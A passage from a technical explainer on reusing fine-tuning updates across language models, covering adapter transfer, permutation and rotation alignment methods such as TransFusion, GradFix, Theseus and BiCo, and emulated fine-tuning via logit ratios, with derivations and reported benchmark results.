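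They made a student by removing nearly every second layer from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base, leaving 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. They then subtracted the newly cut student's weights from the trained student's weights. Finally, they cut the same layers from three post-trained versions of Qwen 3 (an instruction-tuned model, a reasoning model and a hybrid) and added this difference to each.

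The resulting students performed about as well on mathematics as ones distilled separately, but slightly worse on instruction following and general knowledge, mainly for the reasoning-style models. Much of that loss came from badly formed markers around the model's reasoning. The base student had never learned to write these markers. Each separate distillation run would have taken about 12 hours on four H100 GPUs. Transfer was less reliable for Olmo and Llama models.

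Zhou and colleagues also distilled each version separately, which allows a direct check of the assumption behind recycling. They compared the transferred difference with the one from each version's own distillation. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.73 to 0.75 for the instruction-tuned and hybrid models, 0.57 to 0.64 for reasoning models, and 0.30 for Llama. Transfer was most reliable where the similarity was highest, but with only seven models this is suggestive at best.

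Even in the good cases, though, the two releases' updates are not equal. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.75, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.75), or 71% of that length. The updates were about equally long, so transfer can apparently work even when they differ considerably.

### Copying adapters to a new base

Many people who fine-tune a large model train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The most common method, LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. The product BA is a weight difference, so loading an old LoRA adapter onto a new base model reuses an old fine-tuning update. This has sometimes worked poorly.

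Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, trained math and coding adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and copied them to Qwen2.5, which has the same architecture:

| Adapter | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used on Qwen2 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 62.8 |
| Copied from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 40.0 | 32.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on Qwen2.5 | 84.9 | 49.3 | 75.0 |
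| Modified training on Qwen2, copied to Qwen2.5 | 84.6 | 47.7 | 79.3 |

The coding adapter worked as well as a new one, but the math adapter lost half its score on GSM8K. A matching architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that an adapter will transfer, and success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Gu and colleagues found that the model's attention layers behaved similarly after fine-tuning on either release, but its feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge, did not.

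To fix this, they switched off random parts of the feed-forward layers while training the original adapter, so that it relied less on those layers (last row). This nearly removed the need to retrain, but it only helps people who use it before the new base comes out.

Retraining is harder when the data is private. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters that a phone trains on one user's history. In the task it used, a model tags films as that user would. The phone's vendor supplies a general adapter for the task, and the phone personalizes it. When the base model changes, the phone may no longer have the user's original choices to train on.

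In the fairest test of copying, a revised version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with the same architecture replaced the original. Average accuracy over 19 users was 58.9% before the change and 51.6% with the copied adapter. The vendor's new adapter scored 44.5% without personalization, and retraining on the user's history scored 58.3%. Copying kept about half the benefit of personalization, but it changed 23% of the answers that the old model had got right.

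A larger upgrade, from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, went much worse. Some of the adapter's matrices no longer fit, so Chen and colleagues copied only the ones that did. Accuracy was just 0.3 points higher than with no adapter and 16.8 points lower than with the vendor's new adapter. This result is a reason for caution about partial copies across model generations, but it provides little evidence about moving a complete update between close releases.

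The Heirloom system uses the old personalized model to predict tags for the user's stored films, then trains a new adapter on the phone to match those predictions, without copying any weights. Accuracy was 58.1% on the Qwen revision and 56.7% on the Phi upgrade, both within half a percentage point of retraining. The process took 38 minutes on one phone for an upgrade between 4-billion-parameter models.

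### When reuse beats retraining

A transferred update that is not good enough by itself can still be a useful starting point for training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the same 220,000 math examples and moved the updates between them. They then trained the recipients on those examples too. The last checkpoint scored 75.5 on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning, but between 77.2 and 78.8 when they first added the update from any of the other four.

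Further training after the transfer worked even when the transfer itself had been harmful. Adding the earliest checkpoint's update to the last checkpoint cut its score from 65.5 to 19.6, and further training raised it to 78.6. Part of the advantage may come from training on the same examples more than once, since the transferred update already includes a round of training on them. However, anyone who already has the update doesn't need to run that round again.

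Lin and colleagues also carried updates forward through a series of releases, fine-tuning after each transfer and passing the accumulated difference to the next release. On the third checkpoint this scored 67.0, compared with 62.7 when they reused only the previous checkpoint's update and 60.4 with no reuse. On the last two checkpoints, accumulating updates had almost no effect.

The benefit was smaller in later work. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*ReLoRA*, 2026) simulated a new release by training Llama 3.1 further, then adapted it to six tasks. Training that started from a copied adapter gave an average accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 88.8% for a new adapter. Their method, which searches for the best mix of the old adapter and a compressed copy of the change in the base model, averaged 89.9%. It reached a target accuracy up to 8.9 times as fast as training an adapter from scratch.

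Two other groups found no benefit. Zhou and colleagues continued distilling their students after the transfer and got no meaningful improvement. Chen and colleagues found that retraining from the copied adapter gave results about a point worse than retraining from the vendor's new one. The vendor's adapter had already been trained for the task on the new base, whereas Lin and colleagues compared against a base with no such training. Starting from a transferred update therefore seems better than starting from the new base alone, but worse than starting from an update trained on that base.

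Retraining has usually produced a better final model than reusing an old update, so reuse is most attractive when people lack the data or resources to retrain. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, found that old updates often fail on a new model, but that a filtered version of the update did better than fine-tuning on a handful of examples. Full retraining still has an advantage over more elaborate transfer methods, and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) describes the gap left by earlier methods as significant.

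The compute needed for retraining matters most to companies with many fine-tuned models. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take about 8,000 GPU-hours for each new base model. Copying an adapter requires no training, so a company can test the copies first and retrain only the adapters whose copies fail.

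## When weight differences fit the recipient, and how to make them fit

A weight difference transfers to another model only if that model's weights have roughly the same functions as the corresponding weights in the source pair. Closely related models often meet this condition, as Llama 3.0 and 3.1 seem to. Models pretrained separately usually don't, even when they have the same architecture.

Logit differences don't have to fit the recipient's weights because they apply to tokens. Anyone transferring a weight difference has to check whether it fits and adjust it if it doesn't.

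### The same function with different weights

A network with one input number, x, and two hidden units is enough to show how an update can go wrong. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

| Model | Unit 1: in, out | Unit 2: in, out | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
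|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | −1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B (A with its units swapped) | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A after fine-tuning | 1, 5 | −1, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B + A's update | −1, 6 | 1, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B + reordered update | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

In model A, unit 1 handles positive numbers and unit 2 handles negative ones. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives the same output as A for every x. If fine-tuning adds 3 to unit 1's outgoing weight in A, the output for x = 1 rises from 2 to 5. In B, unit 1 handles negative numbers, so the same update leaves the output for 1 unchanged and raises the output for −1 from 3 to 6. Adding 3 to unit 2's outgoing weight instead would reproduce A's change in B.

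Researchers call this freedom to reorder units "permutation symmetry". A layer with 10 units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and the layers of a large language model have thousands of units. Two models that start pretraining from different random weights are very unlikely to end up with the same order. Within a single training run, though, weights change gradually and units mostly keep their places, so an update is much more likely to fit another model with the same ancestor.

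An update can also fail even when every unit is in the right place. If A had already learned to output 5 during further pretraining, adding the old update would raise the output to 8. More generally, a small update Δ changes the recipient's error by about g · Δ, where the gradient g measures how the error responds to a small change in each weight. The gradient depends on the recipient's current weights, so the same Δ can reduce one model's error and increase another's.

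### Linear mode connectivity

One way to check whether two models are compatible is to mix their weights in different proportions and test each mixture:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t between 0 and 1

If L is the loss, or average error, the barrier between the models is the largest amount by which a mixture does worse than the two models' own losses would suggest:

barrier = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

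Two good models have linear mode connectivity when this barrier is close to zero. A and B clearly lack it, because halfway between them both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every x, even though A and B work equally well. Extrapolating between unrelated models can cause a similar collapse.

Measuring the barrier takes no training, and a low barrier suggests that the units are in the same places, but it doesn't guarantee that an update will work. If A has already learned to output 5, the mixtures of its old and new versions are all fine, but adding the old update to the new version overshoots.

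### The OLMo checkpoint experiment

Lin and colleagues also used their five OLMo 2 checkpoints to test how transfer depends on the relationship between models. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the main stage on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a short second stage with higher-quality text and more science and math, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. Because every checkpoint received the same math fine-tuning, differences in the fine-tuning data can't explain the results. The table shows scores on GSM8K:

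| Update added | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
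| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The last checkpoint scored 77.1 with the update from the checkpoint before it, slightly better than with direct fine-tuning. It scored below 20 with the updates from the first two checkpoints.

The relationship between source and recipient matters, apart from the quality of the source. Checkpoint 1 gained most from checkpoint 2's update and nothing from the updates of checkpoints 4 and 5, even though fine-tuning those later checkpoints produced much better models. This is evidence against the explanation that the early updates are simply worse because they come from weaker models.

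The number of training steps is a poor measure of how close that relationship is. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, while checkpoints 3 and 4 are only 6,000 steps apart. Yet checkpoint 3 gained 15.4 points with checkpoint 2's update and lost 1.8 points with checkpoint 4's. The change of training data in the second stage, which raised the score from 24.4 to 64.5, seems to have mattered more than hundreds of thousands of steps on web text.

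Transfer between checkpoints 3 and 4 also worked in only one direction. Checkpoint 3's update improved checkpoint 4 by 4.1 points, but checkpoint 4's update didn't help checkpoint 3. Distance and linear mode connectivity can't explain this, because both are the same in either direction, but the content of the updates might. Checkpoint 4 could already do much of the math before fine-tuning, so it gained only 11.2 points from it, compared with 36.0 for checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 4's update may therefore not contain the skills checkpoint 3 lacked.

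Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of transferred updates. For checkpoints 1 through 5, the best borrowed update closed 18%, 23%, 43%, 75% and 116% of the gap to direct fine-tuning. However, the two strongest checkpoints, 4 and 5, are also very close to each other and come from the same stage, so each had a well-matched source. The experiment can't separate the effect of strength from the effect of a well-matched source, but it does show that strength alone is not enough. Checkpoint 1's update raised checkpoints 2 and 3 by more than 7 points each but lowered the much stronger checkpoints 4 and 5 by 37 and 46 points.

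Lin and colleagues explain the overall pattern by proposing that transfer works best when the two models are close together in a linearly connected region. In the main text, they infer this from the scores and report no measurements of a barrier between any two checkpoints. The inference is plausible but partly circular, because they use successful transfer as evidence of connectivity and then use connectivity to explain successful transfer. Testing mixtures of each pair of checkpoints would show whether there is a barrier between the pairs for which transfer failed.

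The failures may also be limited to some tasks. The updates from checkpoints 1 and 2 cut checkpoint 4's GSM8K score by more than half but raised its score on MATH500, a subset of MATH. If the updates had damaged the model generally, both scores would probably have fallen.

### Reordering the units

When two models were pretrained separately, the most direct repair is to undo the difference in the order of their hidden units. A matching procedure pairs each hidden unit in the source with the recipient unit that has the most similar weights, then applies the same reordering to the update. If P is the matrix that reorders a layer's units, the changes to the incoming weights become PΔ_in, and the changes to the outgoing weights become Δ_outPᵀ. In the toy network, matching the incoming weights would pair A's unit 1 with B's unit 2 and move the update to the right place.

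Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, make this harder. Each layer adds its output to a running list of values that all later layers read, so reordering that list in one layer requires the same reordering in all the others. Attention layers also group their units into heads, which select information from different parts of the text, and mixing units across heads would change what the model computes. TransFusion, the method in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025), therefore matches whole attention heads first and then adjusts the parameters within each matched pair. It uses only the weights and needs no data.

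The gains have been small. A common test uses two versions of CLIP, the image classifier from the original task-arithmetic experiments, that share an architecture but were pretrained separately on different image collections. In a later comparison by the same research group, TransFusion raised the recipient's average accuracy on eight tasks from 60.3% to 61.5%, while direct fine-tuning reached 92.3%.

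The likely reason is that separately trained models are not reordered copies of each other. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* compares the internal values of two such CLIP models on the same images. Images with similar values in one model tended to have similar values in the other, but the models' individual dimensions barely corresponded. A rotation aligned the dimensions much better. One unit in the source may therefore correspond to a mixture of several units in the recipient, which no reordering can express.

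### Keeping only the changes that should help

GradFix, the gradient-sign method from Rinaldi and colleagues, deletes the weight changes in the old update that are likely to do harm and keeps the rest in their original positions. It needs a few labeled examples of the task. For each example, it computes the recipient's gradient, whose sign indicates whether raising or lowering a weight would reduce the error. A majority vote over the examples decides the better direction for each weight. GradFix keeps a change if it points in that direction and sets it to zero otherwise. It then scales the remaining changes and adds them to the recipient's weights.

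A first-order approximation shows why this should help. If δ is the filtered update, then

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

and every δᵢ that survives has the opposite sign to gᵢ. No term in the sum can be positive, so a small enough update can't increase the loss. This assumes that the majority vote found the right signs. If each example independently gives the right sign with probability p, where p is above one half, the vote of N examples is right with probability at least

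1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

With p = 0.6, this guarantees at least 86% accuracy for 100 examples but only 18% for 10, which is worse than guessing. The formula therefore supports voting but doesn't explain why the method works with very few examples.

GradFix seems to work with few labeled examples. With one labeled image per class, it raised CLIP's average accuracy on five tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%, while direct fine-tuning on the full data reached 94.7%. Deleting entries of the old update at random had no effect. Some of the gain comes from the labeled images, since ordinary fine-tuning on them reached 59.9%. By this comparison, the old update added nearly 5 points.

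Rinaldi and colleagues also tested the method with better signs, taken from the recipient's own full fine-tuning. Deleting the entries that disagreed with these signs gave 85.7%, and reversing them gave 92.9%. They conclude that the directions of weight changes transfer between models but the sizes do not.

The 92.9% result is hard to reconcile with this, because all the directions in that test came from the recipient's own fine-tuning and only the sizes came from the source. The evidence against the sizes comes from a variant that multiplied each entry by a number based on the product of two weight changes. Both changes are far smaller than 1, so the variant may have failed only because it shrank the update to almost nothing.

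Filtering also made it possible to combine updates from several sources. Merging the updates of five separately pretrained models without filtering cut the recipient's accuracy from 54.4% to 39.6%, while filtering each update before merging raised it to 67.4%.

### Rotating an update into another model's coordinates

TransFusion and GradFix both require matrices of the same shape. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, dropped this requirement with a method called Theseus. It can move an update between models of different width, meaning that their layers work with different numbers of values. Theseus treats two updates as equivalent if they have similar effects on the models' internal values, and it works layer by layer:

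1. Run the same inputs through both pretrained models and record the values that enter and leave the layer.
2. Find the rotation that brings the source's recorded inputs closest to the recipient's, and a second rotation for the outputs.
3. Use the two rotations to convert the old update into one with the recipient's dimensions.

For step 2, let each row of H_A and H_B hold one token's values in the source and recipient, respectively. The method finds the matrix T that minimizes ‖H_AT − H_B‖² subject to TTᵀ = I, which allows rotation and reflection but no stretching. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is T = UVᵀ. U and V come from the singular value decomposition H_AᵀH_B = UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into two rotations and a set of scaling factors.

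If τ_A is the source's update to the layer, the converted update is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

Read from right to left, this expression converts the recipient's input to the source's coordinates, applies the old update and converts the result back. When the recipient is wider, the new update has the same overall size as the old one.

In one test, Theseus transferred updates to a wider CLIP model that scored 58.8% before the transfer and 90.4% with direct fine-tuning. The transfer raised the score to 64.6% using a single batch of 32 images and to 69.5% using 50 batches. Padding the original update with zeros to fit the wider model gave no improvement. Sending a random update through the same rotations didn't help either, so the gain depended on the content of the update. Solving for the converted update without the rule against stretching gave 42.4% with one batch, because it greatly amplified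 directions that barely appeared in the sample.

Theseus finds the rotations without labels. Rinaldi and colleagues did use labeled data to choose how strongly to apply the result, but the choice made fairly little difference. In one check, accuracy was 71.2% at the original strength and 73.3% at the best strength tested.

They also tried a recipient with twice as many layers. To match the layer counts, they inserted an averaged layer after almost every layer of the source, which left the source unable to work as a classifier. The resulting update still raised the recipient's score from 73.6% to 80.2%. A transferred update can also speed up later training. In the test with the wider model, fine-tuning after the transfer took 50 steps to reach the level that normally took 150.

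*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment* introduces a related method, BiCo, which differs in how it aligns the output side. Suppose a layer receives the input x, written as a row of numbers, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the layer's weights by −ηgᵀx. The whole update is the sum of these changes:

τ = −Σ ηₜgₜᵀxₜ

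Each term combines an input with an output gradient. BiCo therefore finds one rotation from the two models' inputs and another from their output gradients, then converts the update as Theseus does. Computing the gradients requires labeled examples. The derivation is only approximate for the experiments, which used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight.

Aligning the output gradients mattered more than aligning the inputs. In a transfer between two CLIP models with the same architecture, using 100 examples, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, slightly below the recipient's original 62.2%. Aligning only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and aligning both gave 79.7%.

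The papers on Theseus and BiCo both tested transfer between the same kinds of CLIP models, with 20 examples per class for the methods that need data:

| Method | Data needed | Theseus paper | BiCo paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | – | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Plain addition | none | 60.6% | 54.2% |
| TransFusion | none | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| GradFix | labeled examples | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| Theseus | unlabeled examples | 75.5% | 71.1% |
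| BiCo | labeled examples | – | 83.0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | full training set | 92.3% | 92.9% |

Plain addition looks harmless in the paper by Rinaldi and colleagues, who tuned the strength of each update and so could shrink a bad one until it did little damage. It looks clearly harmful in the BiCo paper, where the experiments added each update at full strength. This difference may also be why Theseus did worse in the BiCo paper.

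BiCo closed 68% of the gap to direct fine-tuning in this test, far more than the other methods. With a wider recipient and 100 examples, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, closing 54%. It also worked when the recipient had twice as many layers, where the average rose from 73.0% to 83.2%. (The paper prints a starting average of 70.3%, but its eight scores average 73.0%.)

Anyone who has labeled examples could also train on them. With one example per class and the wider recipient, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning gave 64.1% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for BiCo and 59.9% for Theseus. One step is a weak baseline, though, and a longer run on the same examples might have done better. BiCo's accuracy also depended on the choice of examples, falling from 76.5% to 66.0% when all 100 came from a single class.

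### Separating the update from its starting point

Reordering and rotation deal with mismatched coordinates. They don't deal with the fact that the same training data can call for different changes in different base models. *Fine-Tune Once, Reuse Across Models* addresses this by treating fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. The base model defines a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Fine-tuning multiplies the prior by a factor that represents the task, and the result is the posterior:

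posterior ∝ prior × task factor

If the factor doesn't depend on the prior, it is possible to extract it from one model and combine it with another.

An example with one weight shows how this differs from adding a weight difference. Suppose the weight is 1 in the old base model, the task data favor 5, and both values are equally certain. Fine-tuning then gives 3, so the weight difference is +2. If the weight is 4 in a new base model, adding the difference gives 6, beyond the 5 that the data favor. Combining the new prior with the task factor gives 4.5.

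The example works because normal distributions belong to an exponential family, a class of distributions in which multiplying by a factor amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers. The paper proves that reusable factors exist when the allowed distributions form a half-space, and that no larger convex family works. Ideally, the priors and posteriors of both models stay in the same exponential family.

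An ordinary neural network has a single value for each weight, with no measure of certainty. The method, BTransfer, therefore turns the weights into distributions, transfers the factor, and then turns the new posterior back into weights. It needs one fine-tuning run on the old model and no post-training of the new one. In the simple form of the example, though, the factor still belongs to a particular weight. It would prevent overshooting but not correct a difference in the order of the units.

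### Tests on language models

The language experiments with GradFix, Theseus and BiCo moved narrow skills, mostly text classification, rather than general instruction-following or refusals. They used versions of T5, an older family of Google language models with up to 3 billion parameters in these tests. The table shows the best average for each setup:

| Method and task | Before | After transfer | Direct fine-tuning | Gap closed |
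|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradFix, classification | 43.5 | 58.5 | 89.4 | 33% |
| Theseus, classification | 42.4 | 58.8 | 91.1 | 34% |
| BiCo, classification with a new final layer | 71.1 | 76.1 | 86.8 | 32% |
| Theseus, summarization | 10.5 | 14.4 | 28.2 | 22% |

GradFix moved updates from T5 to FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, using 50 labeled examples per class. The starting score of 43.5 was near chance. Adding the updates unchanged gave 42.1 and fine-tuning on the same examples gave 42.3, so only combining the updates with the examples helped.

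Theseus and BiCo moved updates from the 3-billion-parameter T5 to the smaller T5-Large. In the first Theseus test, the recipient used the source's final classification layer. A separate test trained only a new final layer, using labeled data. The benefit of the transfer shrank quickly as the amount of labeled data increased. With the smallest amount, the transferred update raised the average score from 57.9 to 79.9. With five times as much, the model scored 81.9 without the update, and the update added only 4 points.

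Only the summarization test required the model to write text. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5 to summarize news articles and transferred the update to a T5 model without instruction training. They scored the summaries by their overlap with human-written ones. They report a 36.5% improvement at best, but this is relative to a very low starting score, and the model still reached only about half the score of direct fine-tuning. The strength of the update also mattered more than in the image tests. At four times the original strength, the average score fell to 7.6, below the starting score.

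## The logit difference as a reward: emulated fine-tuning

A logit difference between two small models can be added to a large model's logits because it doesn't have to fit the large model's weights. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, offered an explanation of why this should improve the large model. The difference can be read as a reward, and adding it to another model's logits approximates the result of post-training that model for the same reward. They called the method emulated fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues arrived at essentially the same formula in parallel and called it proxy tuning.

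### From a reward to a model

The derivation starts from the objective of preference training. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, let P⁻(y|x) be the starting model's probability of that answer and r(x, y) its reward. Training looks for the distribution P that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(P ‖ P⁻)

where E is the average over answers drawn from P. The KL divergence is itself an average over the same answers, of log(P/P⁻), so both terms fit inside one average:

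E[r(x, y) − β log(P(y|x) / P⁻(y|x))]

Now define a new distribution:

P\*(y|x) = P⁻(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of P⁻(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(P ‖ P\*)

Only the second term depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best P is P\*.

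The ideal post-trained model therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, if one answer's reward is 0.7 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's about doubles. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, it about quadruples.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the same formula as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the post-trained model is the posterior. They also pointed out that without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

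### From a model back to its reward

The formula also works in reverse. If P⁺ is the post-trained model and training reached the optimum, taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(P⁺(y|x) / P⁻(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved in the DPO paper that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the optimal model. Dropping the term leaves the implicit reward, β log(P⁺/P⁻), which can be used only to compare answers to the same prompt.

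To recover the post-trained model, divide the implicit reward by β, exponentiate it and multiply by P⁻. The β cancels, so nobody needs to know what penalty the developers used:

P⁺ = P⁻ × exp(log(P⁺/P⁻))

This equation is true of any two models that share a vocabulary and give every token some probability. It holds even for a model that learned only by imitating example answers, without a reward, or one trained on gibberish. The method can therefore use any post-trained model, but the equation is no evidence that the difference between two models will transfer to a third, just as the fact that any number a equals b + (a − b) doesn't make a − b useful to add to another number.

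Mitchell and colleagues went further and described the two factors as separating what each stage of training contributed, with knowledge from pretraining in P⁻ and abilities from fine-tuning in the reward. The algebra doesn't establish this either, because any new fact or mistake the small model learned in post-training would also appear in the ratio. Experiments are needed to determine whether the ratio contains mostly behavior that suits other models.

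### Changing the size of the starting model

Emulated fine-tuning keeps the reward and replaces the starting model it multiplies. If the recipient is a base model of size N and the source pair has size M, the result is

P′(y|x) ∝ P⁻_N(y|x) × P⁺_M(y|x) / P⁻_M(y|x)

When N and M are the same model size, the two base models cancel and the formula returns the ordinary post-trained model. Mitchell and colleagues called the case where N is larger "up-scaling", since it uses a small pair to emulate post-training a large model. The opposite case, "down-scaling", combines a small base model with the reward from a large pair. Down-scaling has little practical use, because anyone who has the large post-trained model can run it directly, but it lets researchers vary the two stages of training separately.

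An example with three possible next tokens shows how up-scaling can work. It adapts an illustration by Mitchell and colleagues and uses invented numbers. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. He was born in Paris in 1955. The small models favor the wrong city, and both base models often give the year instead of a place.

| | "1955" | "Paris" | "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 50% | 20% | 30% |
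| Small post-trained model | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Ratio of the two | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Large base model | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Large base × ratio | 0.060 | 0.684 | 0.076 |
| After normalizing | 7% | 83% | 9% |

The small post-trained model's most likely answer is "Beijing", and the large base model's is "1955". Their combination answers "Paris", because the ratio favors places over years and the large model favors the right place over other places.

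The example works well because the ratio is the same for both cities. A source pair can also transfer its errors along with its tendency to answer. Suppose post-training had also made the small model more confident in its mistake, giving "Beijing" 80% and "Paris" 15%. The ratios would then be 2.67 and 0.75, and the combined model would give "Paris" only 62% and "Beijing" 24%.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) later used the same derivation to justify transferring long step-by-step reasoning from a pair of small models to a larger one. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applied it to flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise, so that one low-compute round of reinforcement learning on a small model can steer a large one.

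### Normalizing one token at a time

The formula above applies to complete answers, and nobody can compute its normalizing sum because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each next token and normalize over the vocabulary, as in the table. This is the same as adding the logit difference with α = 1.

Normalizing scores token by token can give a different result from normalizing them over complete answers. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, and the combined models score each at 0.5. After B, the scores of the possible next tokens add up to 1. After A, they add up to only 0.2, because the ratio is low for every token to which the large model gives high probability. Answers beginning with A therefore have a total score of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for B, so A should occur about 17% of the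 time. Token-by-token normalization chooses the first token before computing the scores that follow it, then scales the 0.2 back up to 1, so A occurs 50% of the time.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of error with GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiplied its probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who were both physicists and authors. Normalizing the product at each token gave too much probability to "a great guy", which begins with words plausible after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. These scores correlated at 0.958 with the product over complete answers, but at only 0.090 with the product normalized at each token.

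Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several answers in parallel and weights each one to correct for the token-by-token rescaling. It periodically drops answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. In their tests on reasoning and text generation, closer approximations to the complete-answer product mostly came with higher accuracy. They tested products of models, not ratios, so the size of the error in emulated fine-tuning is unknown.

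There is some reason to expect a smaller error with a ratio. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that in an optimally trained model the implicit reward for a single token is

β log(P⁺/P⁻) = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the token's own reward and V is the value of the text so far, meaning the reward still to come, less the penalty. The ratio for each token thus already includes some lookahead. For the source pair's own base model this lookahead is exact, and normalizing each token loses nothing.

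The lookahead may be wrong for a larger recipient, because V is based on the small model writing the rest of the answer. For example, post-training might teach a small model not to begin long calculations, since it usually makes a mistake partway through. The implicit reward would then discourage a large model from beginning calculations it could finish correctly.

### Scaling pretraining and fine-tuning separately

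Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of models:

- Llama 1, with base models of 7 and 65 billion parameters. The post-trained models were Vicuna models of 7 and 33 billion parameters, the largest available, which another group had trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT.
- Llama 2, at 7 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's chat models.
- Falcon, at 7 and 180 billion parameters, with chat models trained by supervised fine-tuning on conversations.

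Of the models tested, only the Llama 2 chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the others, the reward is purely a way of describing the model.

The prompts were 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, such as asking for a film recommendation, and 256 questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum about science, history and other topics. For each family, the researchers compared the small post-trained model, the large one, the up-scaled combination and the down-scaled combination. They scaled the scores so that the small post-trained model scored 0 and the large one scored 1.

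Averaged over all families and both datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality and improved helpfulness less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factuality. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale fine-tuning mainly makes answers more helpful.

The 70% is not comparable with the gap-closed figures for other transfers, because it is measured from a small model that is already an assistant rather than from the recipient before the transfer. It therefore measures how much a large base model adds to that assistant, and is only weak evidence of how much of the large model's own post-training the small pair could replace.

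GPT-4 graded the answers. It counted the factual errors in each one to measure factuality, and estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied to measure helpfulness. These measures overlap, since a critical user presumably objects to factual errors. The error count also favors models that make fewer claims, because it isn't adjusted for answer length.

To check the factuality grades, the researchers asked GPT-4 and paid annotators to look for errors in 100 answers from a Falcon model. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. The researchers then carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 was wrong about at least 9 of the 100 answers. That accuracy is probably good enough for comparing averages. The researchers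 reported no similar check of the helpfulness grades, so the conclusion about fine-tuning is less certain than the one about pretraining.

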